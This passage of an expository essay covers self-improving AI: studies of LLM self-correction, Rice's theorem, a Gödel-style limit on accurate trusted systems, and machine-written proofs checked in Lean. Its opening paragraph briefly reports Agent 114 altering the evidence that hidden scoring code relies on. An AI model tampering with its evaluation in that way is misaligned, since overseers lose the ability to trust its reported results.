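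A system that also revised its test would need some way to tell whether the new test was better, and any further test used for that would raise the same question. A more modest precaution is to deny the program access to the test. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), a system called AIDE² keeps a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation. But the case of Agent 114 shows that hiding the scoring code is not enough if the program can alter the evidence the code uses.

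### Can a language model correct itself without help?

The coding agents get their corrections from outside, by running programs and seeing what happens. Researchers have also asked whether a language model can find mistakes in its reasoning just by rereading it.

Early results were discouraging. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang and colleagues (2023) had models solve school arithmetic problems, review their answers, and answer again. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.9% to 75.1% after one review and 74.7% after two. When the researchers used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop, its accuracy rose to 84.3%. Some of that rise came from the experiment's design, because the model tried again only when it was wrong and so could never change a right answer to a wrong one.

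Later work showed that training could change this. Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, gave a Google model two attempts at competition mathematics problems without telling it whether its first answer was right. Before the training, its accuracy dropped from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second. They then trained it by rewarding correct second answers, with an extra reward when the first answer had been wrong. After the training, its accuracy rose from 60.0% on the first attempt to 64.4% on the second. The model needed outside feedback to learn to correct itself, but could then do so without that feedback.

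Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models that miss their own mistakes can't recognise them or just don't check for them. He placed the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own half-finished answer. Fourteen models without special training in reasoning often corrected the user's error but carried on from their own. On average, their success rate was about 64.5% lower when the error was their own. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the gap. The models could evidently recognise these errors, but usually didn't check for them.

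Gödel's theorem has nothing to do with a chatbot's repeated mistakes in school arithmetic. A short program can check such arithmetic, and no theorem prevents a language model from doing so too. The mistakes come from a gap in the chatbot's training and do not show that machines cannot question their own rules. Better training could not, however, let a consistent system prove its own consistency.

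### What passing a test establishes

Suppose a rule labels every whole number 0 or 1 based on the last three digits of its binary form. The rule uses some of these digits, and the label is 1 if an odd number of them are 1s. We don't know which digits it uses, so there are eight possible rules. We test 3, 5 and 6, which are 011, 101 and 110 in binary, and get the labels 0, 1 and 1.

A program that looks only at the first of the three digits passes all three tests, and so does one that looks at the other two. But they disagree about 1 (001 in binary), so at least one of them is wrong. If we had tested 1 instead of 6, the three answers would have left only one rule, and we would have known the right label for every whole number.

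In *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, Lu (2026) studies when a program that learns from a teacher can safely do without one. A few tests can prove that a program is correct on infinitely many inputs if we already know enough about the possible rules. But Lu shows that no general procedure can work out from the code of arbitrary programs which tests would be enough, even when there are only two programs to tell apart. This is because the two programs may be different ways of writing the same rule, in which case a search for an input on which they differ never ends.

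In his experiments, a program often stops learning with a very low error rate but still gives wrong answers to some rare inputs. An error rate of 0.3% might be fine for sorting photographs but not for deciding which proofs to accept, since accepting a single proof of 0 = 1 ruins a theorem prover.

### Rice's theorem

A theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 limits how thoroughly a program can check its successor by analysing the code. If a property depends only on what programs do, not on how they are written, and some programs have it while others don't, then no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether that program has the property.

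The proof uses Turing's result that no program can determine, for every program, whether it halts. Suppose a program D could always determine whether any given program would ever delete a file.

1. Take any program P, and write a program Q that first simulates P, without touching any real files, and then deletes a file.
2. If P halts, Q reaches its last instruction and deletes the file. If P never halts, Q never gets that far.
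3. So D's answer about Q also tells us whether P halts. Since no program can tell us this for every P, D cannot exist.

A similar construction works for any other property of the kind Rice described, including "this program is a safe successor", once "safe" is defined in terms of what the program does.

Rice's theorem rules out a single method that gives the right answer for every program, but it doesn't prevent anyone from verifying a particular one. For example, a program will never delete files if it contains no instruction for deleting them and can't call another program that does. A test may also answer "don't know", or accept only programs written in a form that makes them easy to check. Davis and Myreen could verify Milawa's machine code despite the theorem because they had to check only one program, which was designed to be verified. A self-modifying system could likewise reject every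 successor that doesn't come with a proof of safety, though it would also reject many safe programs.

Precautions outside the program are another way to avoid the problem. Zhang and colleagues ran their agents in isolated environments with strict time limits. No program can predict in general whether an agent will halt, but a time limit can stop the agent without that prediction.

### A question that a trusted system must decline

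If a test may answer "don't know", it can avoid ever being wrong. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, use Gödel's method to show what this costs. They define three properties of an AI system that either answers a question or declines it:

- The system is *accurate* if every answer it gives is right.
- People *trust* it if they assume that it is accurate. They may have a proof, a long record of success, or bad reasons.
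- It has *human-level reasoning* if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving it too.

Their theorem is that no system can have all three. In the simplest case, the system A always finishes and involves no randomness. Someone asks A whether programs halt, and A replies "halts", "doesn't halt" or "don't know". Let G be a program that contains its own text and does the following:

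Ask A whether G halts. If A replies "halts", run forever. Otherwise, stop.

1. If A replied "halts", G would run forever, and A would be wrong. An accurate A therefore never gives this reply.
2. So G receives some other reply and stops.
3. The reply "doesn't halt" would then be wrong as well, so A has to reply "don't know".
4. A person who trusts A can go through steps 1 and 2 and conclude that G halts.

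To cover systems that may run forever or make random choices, Panigrahy and Sharan use a program that examines a complete record of A's working instead of calling A. If the record is genuine and ends with the verdict that a given program always halts, their program runs that program and puts "Not" in front of its output. If A gave this verdict about their program itself, the program's output would have to equal itself with "Not" in front, which is impossible. They state that A could therefore never give this verdict, even if A were inaccurate. That isn't quite right, because with an inaccurate A their program may run itself forever and produce no output to contradict. The theorem still holds, because it assumes that A is accurate.

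Schmidhuber dismissed a similar worry by saying that such results concern unlimited domains, but this result also has a version with a time limit. For any number of steps N, there is a program that doesn't halt within N steps if A is accurate, and the proof of this is short. A must run for almost N steps to reach this answer itself. If it answered sooner, the program would use the answer to halt within the limit and make A wrong.

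Allowing small errors doesn't remove the limit either. Suppose that A either gives a probability within 0.25 of the true one or gives no answer. If A always finishes, there is a program G that provably halts with a probability of at least 0.99, but for which A gives no answer. Adding the answer about G to A doesn't help, because the improved system has a G of its own, just as each stage of Lucas's Gödelizing machine has its own Gödel sentence.

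The argument closely resembles Lucas's game, in which the mechanist vouched that T was consistent and Lucas then asserted G(T). Here, the people who trust A supply the corresponding assumption and use it to settle the question A has to decline. But Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not trying to separate human reasoning from every AI system. They note the objection that people cannot be certain of their own soundness either, and their theorem applies only to a system that is both accurate and trusted. It leaves open whether some program that nobody has reason to trust can solve everything people can, a possibility Gödel had also left open in 1951.

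The title of the theorem's third property is a little misleading, though, because being human gives nobody an advantage here. A second program that assumes A is accurate can also conclude that G halts. A person can also be in A's position. Suppose a computer asks a mathematician, "Will I stop after you reply?", and then does the opposite of what she predicts. If she never gives a wrong answer, she has to decline, but a colleague who trusts her can work out what the computer will do. Whiteley's sentence about Lucas likewise creates a problem only for the person it targets.

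The person's solution also depends on her trust that A is accurate. She can prove only that if A is accurate, then G halts, and a program could prove the same conditional, as with Lucas's G(T). The theorem applies only to accurate systems, but she may have no way of knowing that A is accurate.

### Mathematics written by machines

In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI (2026) released 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model wrote. Many came with proofs in Lean, the prover whose rules Carneiro studied. According to The Next Web, OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

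Results like these don't contradict Lucas and Penrose's main claim, because Lean's checker follows fixed rules. Every theorem it accepts without added axioms belongs to one formal system. If that system is consistent, then, as Lucas could say he predicted, the checker will never accept a proof of the system's own consistency, however good the model becomes at finding proofs.

But a mathematician who submits her own proofs to Lean can't get it to accept that statement either. Ordinary mathematics fits within ZFC, so published theorems don't show that people can go beyond every formal system.

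The model that looks for proofs is a separate program from the checker. The model can make mistakes, contradict itself and try again, and the checker rejects the attempts that fail. If someone asked the model whether Lean was consistent, it could answer yes and explain why people believe it is, but the checker would not accept the explanation as a proof. A mathematician who trusts Lean is in a similar position. Her reasons may be better than the model's, but Gödel's theorem doesn't show that no program could have reasons of that kind.

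The manuscripts count against Penrose's view that people understand mathematics through a general ability that no program could have. Finding a new proof is one of the most impressive things people do with this ability. If a program can do this in a wide range of subjects, we have less reason to think that such work needs a process no computer can carry out. The model learned from proofs written by people, but students learn that way too, and the model is still a program when it finds a new proof.
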